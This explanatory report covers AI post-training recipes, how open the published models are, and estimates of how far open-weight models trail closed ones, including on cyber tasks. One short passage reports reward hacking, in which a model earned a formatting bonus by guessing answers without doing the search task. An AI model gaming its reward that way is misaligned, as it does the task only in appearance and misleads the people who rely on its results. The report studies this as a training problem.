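# Measuring the gap between open and closed post-training pipelines

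## What is post-training, and what counts as open?

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two main phases. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, further training teaches it to answer questions, write code, use tools and refuse some requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their post-training methods and data private. Other developers let anyone download their models, and a few also publish the data and code. It is hard to measure how far the open efforts trail the private ones, and how much of that gap comes from post-training, because most published figures compare finished models, which combine the effects of both phases.

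### From text predictor to assistant

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, chosen from a pool 10 to 20 times larger. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

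A post-training recipe consists of the data, code, settings and order of stages that produce this change. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022. By Lambert's count, it used roughly 10,000 example responses, 100,000 comparisons between responses and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown much longer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a recent one in unusual detail. The team at Amazon took GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a downloadable base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and put it through eight successive stages.

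The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It still trains by predicting the next token, but it learns to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation. Rufus-Air used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, containing 27 billion tokens of assistant text, and trained on 512 GPUs. The responses serve as the labels, and nobody at Amazon wrote them. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, wrote the responses in several of the datasets. The team made three passes over the data, but test scores flattened during the first, so it carried forward a copy of the model saved partway through the second.

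Then came reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here the model has no example to copy. It attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, which the Amazon team used in a later stage, the size and direction of the push for attempt *i* depend on its advantage:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

where r_i is the reward for that attempt and the mean runs over all 16 attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. A great deal of the work therefore goes into choosing problems of the right difficulty. For its reasoning stage the team dropped problems that the model solved more than 80% of the time and problems that it never solved.

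RLVR needs problems with an answer key, which are much cheaper to label than problems with worked solutions. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage drew on 121,161 prompts in maths, science and puzzles, and its coding stage on 29,405 programming problems with tests. The main expense is the computing needed to generate attempts. The reasoning stage ran on 64 GPUs and the coding stage on 256, with 64 attempts at each coding problem, or about 230,000 attempted programs by the time the team stopped. During the coding stage, the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, rose from 68.6 to 75.9. Chang and colleagues give no running times for these stages, but Lambert reports about 28 days on 224 GPUs for the reinforcement learning run behind one fully open model, Olmo 3.1. A further Rufus-Air stage trained the model to follow detailed instructions, using about 27,000 synthetic prompts and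 conversations. Programs checked what they could, such as paragraph counts and forbidden words, and another language model judged the rest.

Agent training extends the method to tasks that take many steps. It needs RL environments, which are simulated tasks with tools and a scoring rule. In one Rufus-Air environment, the model has to build a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks by calling the tools of a mock music service, and a program then checks the service's database for the playlist. Rufus-Air has about 2,000 tasks of this sort, 4,000 in software and 2,200 research questions for web search. These counts understate the work involved, because a single attempt can take a hundred tool calls and each software task needs its own sealed-off computer and test suite. The Amazon team trained its software agent for as long as the available compute allowed, rather than until scores levelled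 off. That stage added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the gain had disappeared by the final model.

The search stage also produced a small case of reward hacking, in which a model gets reward without doing the task. The team gave a bonus for correctly formatted answers, and the model learned to earn it by guessing without searching. Rufus-Air leaves preference training until last because of concerns about reward hacking.

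Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), covers qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is helpful or well written. People compare pairs of responses, though AI models now do much of the comparing. A separate reward model learns to give each response a score r, such that the probability of the winner beating the loser is

P(winner beats loser) = σ(r_winner − r_loser)

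where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The assistant then trains to raise its reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Many open projects have used a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. Lambert credits it with 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. Amazon's team kept the full method but took a public reward model off the shelf, so this stage also used no new human labels. It raised Rufus-Air's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%.

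Rufus-Air is least useful as an example for safety training, because no stage before RLHF scores responses for harmful content. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a dedicated safety procedure that uses SFT and DPO. The model being trained samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, and a system instruction forces one refusal as well. The training set also includes ordinary instruction data, because otherwise nearly every short request would be paired with a refusal, and a model could easily learn to refuse short requests. Generating a few short answers per prompt takes little compute compared with the agent stages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) instead puts safety environments in the same RLVR run as code, reasoning and chat.

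Some pipelines combine stages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also from NVIDIA, runs RLVR and RLHF jointly and sends each sample to whichever checker or reward model suits it.

### Three tiers of openness

A developer can publish any of these components and withhold the others, so Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient and assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately. Three tiers are enough for measuring gaps.

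A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, code and recipe. One example is Olmo 3, which can be traced back to its training data, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. An open-weight model can be downloaded, but its developer withholds some or all of the data or recipe. One example is Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) presents Kimi K3 as a challenger to the best frontier models. Closed models, such as those in Anthropic's Claude Fable series, can be used only through an interface that their developer controls.

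| Tier | What an outsider can inspect | What an outsider can rerun | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and recipe | The finished model and, with enough compute, its training | Any ingredient, followed by retraining |
| Open-weight | Weights, architecture and the probability of every possible next token | The finished model, in a fixed version | The weights, by further training, and all the software around them |
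| Closed | Outputs, plus whatever the developer documents | Queries to the version on offer that day | Prompts and whatever settings the interface allows |

The difference between the bottom two rows matters to anyone trying to repeat a measurement. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both versions of GPT-3.5 have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the comparison. The top row allows experiments that weights alone do not. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), researchers could insert new facts into Olmo's training data and watch the model memorise and forget them only because Olmo came with that data.

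Very few prominent models reach the top row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none shipped the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Initiative, a nonprofit that has long maintained the standard definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for processing data and training, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

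In Mozilla's table, "open" means downloadable, and Mozilla chose which releases counted as "notable", so the finding describes prominent releases and not the whole field. Mozilla's own introduction mentions a Swiss consortium that released weights, data and training code. The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside the table come from the Initiative's older definition of open source software, which doesn't cover training data, so a reader cannot tell exactly how strictly Mozilla applied the newer definition.

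The Open Source Initiative's AI definition is looser than the fully open tier, since it accepts a description of data that a developer cannot share, but all sixteen releases still failed to meet it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets it stay secret makes no sense. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies that the requirement makes full reproduction possible without mandating it, as has always been true of open source software.

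Headlines about "open versus closed" compare the best closed model with the best downloadable one, which is open-weight. A difference in score between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable, for example, reflects two different base models and two training recipes that Moonshot and Anthropic keep partly or wholly secret. The difference helps show how good a model people can download, but it is almost no evidence of how good the published recipes are.

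### Cases that fit no tier neatly

The most common complication is partly released data. NVIDIA states that it is releasing the training data and recipe for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* along with the weights. It lists several named collections, including one for post-training, but anyone rerunning the training would first have to check whether they include all the data the model was trained on. Rufus-Air has a public recipe, but its base model came without its pretraining data, and parts of the recipe rely on Amazon's own systems, including an internal search engine for the search stage and in-house changes to the tool environments. Another team could therefore follow the recipe closely but not repeat it exactly.

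Licence terms are independent of the tiers. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a user must be free to run a system for any purpose without asking permission, so a licence that bars certain uses or users fails, even if the model is easy to download. OpenUK says Meta's Llama 2, which set off much of the current wave of releases in 2023, was never open source. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that this does not make them open source AI. The licence governs what people may do with the weights and does not make the data or code available.

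An open-weight model used through a website may differ from the version available for download. The host may add a hidden instruction, a content filter or a search tool, or run a compressed copy of the weights. The download itself may also come in more than one form. NVIDIA, for example, offers Nemotron 3 Ultra both at standard precision and in a compressed version. Anyone reporting a test result for an "open model" should therefore name the copy and the host.

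Finally, a closed lab can release open weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are free to download, but the company has not published their training recipe. They count as open on a chart, but researchers studying post-training methods can learn roughly as much from them as from any other model whose recipe is unpublished.

### Gaps between models, recipes and products

A model gap is a difference between two finished sets of weights, whatever caused it. Better pretraining data, a larger base model or more careful post-training could each produce the same five-point gap on a benchmark.

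Comparing post-training recipes requires holding the base model fixed. Amazon's Rufus-Air, INTELLECT-3 and Z.ai's own version were all post-trained from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and Chang and colleagues tested them under the same conditions. On IFBench, which measures how exactly a model follows instructions, Rufus-Air scored 76.9, Z.ai's version 33.6 and INTELLECT-3 29.3. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, all three scored between 72.4 and 75.6. In creative writing, Z.ai's version beat Rufus-Air, 60.3% to 53.0%. The effect of the recipe can therefore vary greatly from one skill to another. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since Z.ai released its version more than a year earlier and Amazon could use public data that appeared in the meantime. All three recipes are also for downloadable models. Directly measuring the gap between open and closed recipes would require applying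 Anthropic's or OpenAI's recipe to an open base, which no outsider can do.

A product gap is a difference between the services people use, including their filters, search tools and hidden instructions. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that changing the software around a model can affect performance more than switching to a different model. In its September edition, Mozilla notes that the scores for two of the leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks, meaning backup arrangements for requests that the main model does not handle. Comparing such a score with one for downloaded weights alone means comparing a product with a model. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could compare closed systems as complete products if the versions did not change. But the researchers could not explain why one did better, because the language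 model is only one component and nobody outside the company can test it alone.

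## How far behind are open models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones. Most estimates since late 2025 put the gap in general capability at three to six months. These figures compare finished models, not recipes, and a fully open model such as Olmo 3 could be much further behind without affecting them.

### Lag and score gap

An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and the day a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts its lag at 130 days. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024.

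A score gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on one date. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points on the index that Raschka used, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337, a gap of 31 points. On a chart of the best scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

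### One scale for models that took different tests

Both measures need a score that is comparable across models, and a single benchmark is a poor source of one. In early 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, compared OpenAI's o1 with Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model on Epoch's tests. The size of o1's lead depended on the benchmark: it was 20 percentage points on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 29 on the hardest problems in a maths benchmark. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between new models once they all score close to 100%, and developers then move on to harder tests that the older models never took.

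Item response theory (IRT) is a way round this. It comes from the study of exams, and it estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. A candidate's chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the same function that turned a difference in rewards into a probability in preference training. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

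An invented example shows how the method links tests. Let both slopes equal 1, and suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. P's capability then equals the difficulty of the easy test, and the hard test is one unit harder, because σ(−1) is about 0.27. Model Q took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts Q one unit above the hard test and two units above P. Because P took both tests, they can be placed on the same scale, and the formula predicts that Q would score 88% on the easy test.

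With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer results. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and the zero point is arbitrary.

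Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Before fitting the index, it rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point step should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and there is no maximum score.

The method's main weakness is that it reduces each model to one number. This works fairly well overall, because Ho and colleagues' formula explains about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A lag on such an index is therefore an average over skills and can hide large differences on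 particular ones, such as Rufus-Air's lead on IFBench.

### From a year to a few months

Epoch AI published its first estimate in 2024. Ben Cottier, who led the research, told Time that the best open model had "a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI has since made two estimates using the ECI, in October 2025 and May 2026.

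| Published | Period covered | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Open models available in 2024 | About a year | Predates the ECI |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |

The table is only weak evidence that open developers nearly caught up during 2025, or that they then slipped back a little.

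The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it includes the period in which the earlier report found a lag of about a year. Progress after 2024 therefore can't explain all of the difference. The lag for Llama 3.1 405B also changed, from 16 months to roughly zero, because Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. On the index, GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130. Closed models had improved so slowly over the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that two points in either direction could change Llama's lag by more than a year, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a tie.

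Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly between October and May, but the later estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The calculation had also changed. The October figure averages the horizontal distance between the two lines over a range of scores, while the May figure averages it over days. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes the distances between models. o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in October, but the two were less than three points apart by May. Because the scale can shift that much, a change from seven points to eight means little.

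The rule for counting a tie matters more than the change between the two dates. For each day in the May analysis, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It tested this by resampling the benchmark scores many times and refitting the index each time. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This is generous to open models, since Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, would count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, if it scored higher in just 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

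Six months also fits the 8-point score gap better than four months does. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is best read as an estimate that gives open models the benefit of the doubt.

The published lag could be too long or too short. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026 but had too few benchmark results to receive an ECI score in the May analysis. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the published lag is too long. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too short because closed labs don't always release their strongest models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity.

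None of these lags isolates post-training. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nearly four months after GPT-5 and scored 3.5 points lower. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixteenth of the computing power, but labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the smaller training run rather than the recipe.

### Why the lag grows between releases

The most recent estimates use a different index, the Progress Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from its own evaluations. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory (IRT) estimate of general capability. Using this index, Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models trailed by two to six months when they came out. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

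Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach 337, which had come out 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed, because the lag is counted from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's score.

The lag therefore rises by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. The score gap changes only when either side releases a new leader. An open model's lag is lowest on the day it is released. Kimi's was 64 days at release but averaged about 79 over its first 29 days. So Raschka's release-day figures will tend to be lower than a daily average like Epoch AI's May estimate, even if the models are the same.

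Snapshots of the score gap have a similar problem. Mozilla reports a gap of five ECI points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of eight for January to May. The gap could have been unusually small that day without having narrowed for good.

The lag also depends on which open models a user can or will run. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. Its score of 323 matched that of Claude Fable 5. A company that couldn't use Chinese models was therefore about six months behind the frontier, while a company without that restriction was about three months behind.

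### A trend line that reached zero

In the spring and summer of 2026, many charts showed the lag shrinking fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) plots 23 open models, each of which beat every earlier open model. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. These figures come from the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis product, which is a weighted average of test results, unlike the Progress Index.

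Jamie Dborin, founder of Doubleword, drew a line of best fit through a similar chart in June and extended it until it reached zero lag, around 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026) used that date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, but then argued against the prediction. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

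There were other reasons for doubt in June. The newest model on yaroslavvb's chart, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had a lag of 3.4 months, so the lag had already risen from its low point in April. The score gap was also large, with GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 at 60. And Dborin's straight line, if extended into 2027, would fall below zero, which would mean open models reaching each new score before any closed model did.

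Raschka published his figures on the date the line had predicted. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind and 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2. By that measure the prediction failed, and Dborin's flat average was more accurate.

Raschka's index differs from the one Dborin extrapolated, so this isn't an exact test. The current Intelligence Index wouldn't provide one either. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists at least seven revisions between June and November, and none of the nine evaluations in the November version had been in the June version in the same form. The nearest later reading on Dborin's index is from 1 September, when Mozilla found the best open model close to the closed leader but still three points behind.

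### Should the gap close in the long run?

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer can depend on the units. They imagine two developers. One spends a fixed amount on computing and improves only because hardware and algorithms improve. The other enjoys the same improvements and also spends exponentially more each year. Effective computing power grows by a factor of *a* per year for the first and by a larger factor *b* for the second. After *t* years, the score gap is

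P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

where C₀ is the computing power they both start with and P converts computing power into a score.

If the score has a ceiling, as on any benchmark marked out of 100%, the gap usually widens at first but eventually shrinks to zero as both developers approach the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

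Two measures of nearly the same skill can show very different gaps between models. Suppose a task is a chain of independent steps that must all be right. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and a model that gets 99.5% right has an even chance at about 138. The models are half a percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but the second can complete tasks twice as long with the same chance of success. Someone who checks an AI programmer's work every hour might barely notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave it alone for a week.

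The ECI has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues' work as evidence that underlying capability rises in step with the logarithm of computing power, which is fast enough for the gap to persist. Under these assumptions, the gap in ECI points should keep widening even as the gap on each benchmark closes.

Under the same assumptions, the fixed-budget developer has as much computing power after *t* years as its rival had after *t* × (ln *a* / ln *b*) years. The lag doesn't depend on the function P, so it is the same whichever test is used. If *a* were 4 and *b* were 10, the lag would grow by almost five months every year, even on benchmarks where both developers were approaching 100%.

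The recorded lags haven't grown like that, probably because the leading open developers are not on fixed budgets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about three times as much computing power for V4-Pro in April 2026 as for V3 in December 2024. The theory also assumes that both sides share every advance in algorithms and data. Fogelson and colleagues accept that a closed lab may keep some advances to itself, which would slow the others down. A secret post-training recipe is one example.

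Task length is a useful check because it has no ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From a fit to METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed models by about 4.4 months. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months.

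Mozilla also found that task length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. The theory predicts the reverse for a developer on a fixed budget. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the forecast depends on extending two fitted trends, much as Dborin's depended on extending one.

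## Why do estimates of the lag disagree?

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two months to ten. Some of that spread arises because researchers count the months in different ways, but more of it comes from their choice of test. Open models tend to trail further on private benchmarks than on public ones, and further on long tasks than on short ones. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between public and private benchmarks comes from keeping the questions secret.

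### Public and private benchmarks

The longest of the recent estimates, 8 to 10 months, comes from a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong. It covered eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, whose questions anyone can read. The lag was only 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks.

The researchers set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the lag between the release of the first closed model to cross it and the release of the first open model to do so. Where those models were o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, the lag was about 4.3 months. Some benchmarks lacked scores for important models, so the researchers dropped thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result, a judgement they mostly left to Claude Opus 4.7. About 110 measurements remained.

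This method can give a longer lag than Raschka's, even from the same scores. Suppose three closed models score 30% in January, 35% in March and 41% in May, and no open model reaches 30% until one scores 41% in October. Raschka would measure from the first closed model to reach 41% and report a lag of five months. The threshold method would record a lag for each of the three closed scores (nine, seven and five months), for an average of seven. This is why one of the study's data points for Kimi K2.5 shows a gap of about ten months, although the researchers say the model was closer to the frontier than that.

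Each measurement also has two possible dates. The study dates R1's 4.3-month lag to January 2025, when R1 closed the gap. This is a backward-looking lag, which measures how far back one must go to find closed models as good as the best open model of the day. A forward-looking lag would be dated to September 2024, when the gap opened, and would measure how long open models took to reach what was then the closed frontier. Nobody can calculate the forward-looking lag for today's best closed models until open models match them.

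A backward-looking average leaves out lags that haven't ended yet, and these can be long. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looked at a single private benchmark, WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. R1 scored lower than o1-preview, and 11 months after o1-preview's release no open model had matched its score.

The researchers behind the 17-benchmark study list several biases. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 are developers' own, which mainly makes the early history less reliable. The others mostly affect the private benchmarks, and they all tend to lengthen the lag:

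- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through another hosting company. A badly configured host lowers the open model's score.
- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky.
- Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, for example, which could have raised closed scores.

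The true private lag could therefore be shorter than 8 to 10 months, though nobody has worked out by how much.

A bigger problem is that the public and private benchmarks test different things. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private, so if open models do badly on them, the data don't show whether the cause is weak reasoning or unfamiliar questions. It would help to run the same models under the same conditions on a public and a private test of roughly the same skill.

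### Two software tests compared

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, included two software benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). One is SWE-bench Verified, a public test of bug fixing. The other is PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result.

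Poor hosting is unlikely to explain these scores, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

| | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Gap to Opus 4.8, percentage points | 11.8 | 19.0 |
| Gap to GPT-5.5, percentage points | 5.7 | 36.3 |
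| Gap to Opus 4.8, log-odds | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gap to GPT-5.5, log-odds | 0.34 | 1.60 |

In percentage points, GLM-5.2 is further behind both closed models on the private test. But percentage points are a poor unit for comparing tests of different difficulty, because scores bunch together near 100%. Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a score *p* are

ln(p / (1 − p))

GLM-5.2's log-odds of solving a SWE-bench Verified task are ln(0.753 / 0.247), or 1.11. Opus 4.8's are ln(0.871 / 0.129), or 1.91, so the gap is 0.80. Item response theory also uses log-odds. If one number captured a model's ability, and two tests had the same slope, the gap between two models would be the same on both tests.

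The gap for Opus 4.8 is almost the same on both tests, at 0.80 and 0.77. The gap for GPT-5.5 is nearly five times as large on the private test, which is far too big a difference to be noise given CAISI's error margins. Different slopes wouldn't explain this, because a steeper slope on PortBench would multiply both gaps by the same factor.

When a model does worse on a private test than on a public one, people usually suspect contamination, meaning that test questions or answers leaked into the training data. If contamination had inflated only GLM-5.2's public score, GLM-5.2 should have fallen further behind both closed models on PortBench, but it fell further behind only GPT-5.5. Between the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench, GLM-5.2's score fell by 1.45 in log-odds, Opus 4.8's by 1.48, and GPT-5.5's by only 0.18. So either GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both had an advantage on SWE-bench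 Verified, or GPT-5.5 is unusually good at translating programs. Two tests are too few to tell which, and comparing GLM-5.2 with only one of the closed models would have led to a misleadingly simple conclusion.

Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark without seeing its answers, by using tasks that resemble it. The difference between Z.ai's and CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 gives some reason to suspect this. Z.ai placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implied a lag of at most two months, since Opus 4.7 had come out only two months before GLM-5.2. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months older than GLM-5.2. Part of the difference may arise because PortBench tests a narrower skill.

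Old public tests can hide a gap altogether. On CAISI's three maths benchmarks, every model scored between 95% and 100%, and GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that because every benchmark is the product of a particular era, it is a mistake to judge all models on one fixed set. An average that includes many saturated tests will make open models look closer to closed models than they are.

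### How far behind are open models on cyber tasks?

Several organisations have estimated the lag in cyber capability, meaning how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. Their estimates range from four to seven months and are easier to reconcile than estimates of the general lag, because the evaluators published more about what they tested and when.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test.

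The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 had not led the field even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this range was longer than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has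 fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks cyber skill.

CAISI independently estimated a lag of about four months, the same as AISI found on its short tasks. CAISI based its estimate on an index of several cyber benchmarks, on which GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's estimate came in October and looks longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. By then Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Epoch AI warned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

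The UK AISI and Epoch AI figures differ at least partly because they use different dates. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August. If we use the announcement date, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind GPT-5.5 and five behind GPT-5.4, well inside AISI's range. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, so using the date people could download them would give a lag somewhere in between.

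Between those two estimates, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It achieved the benchmark's most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

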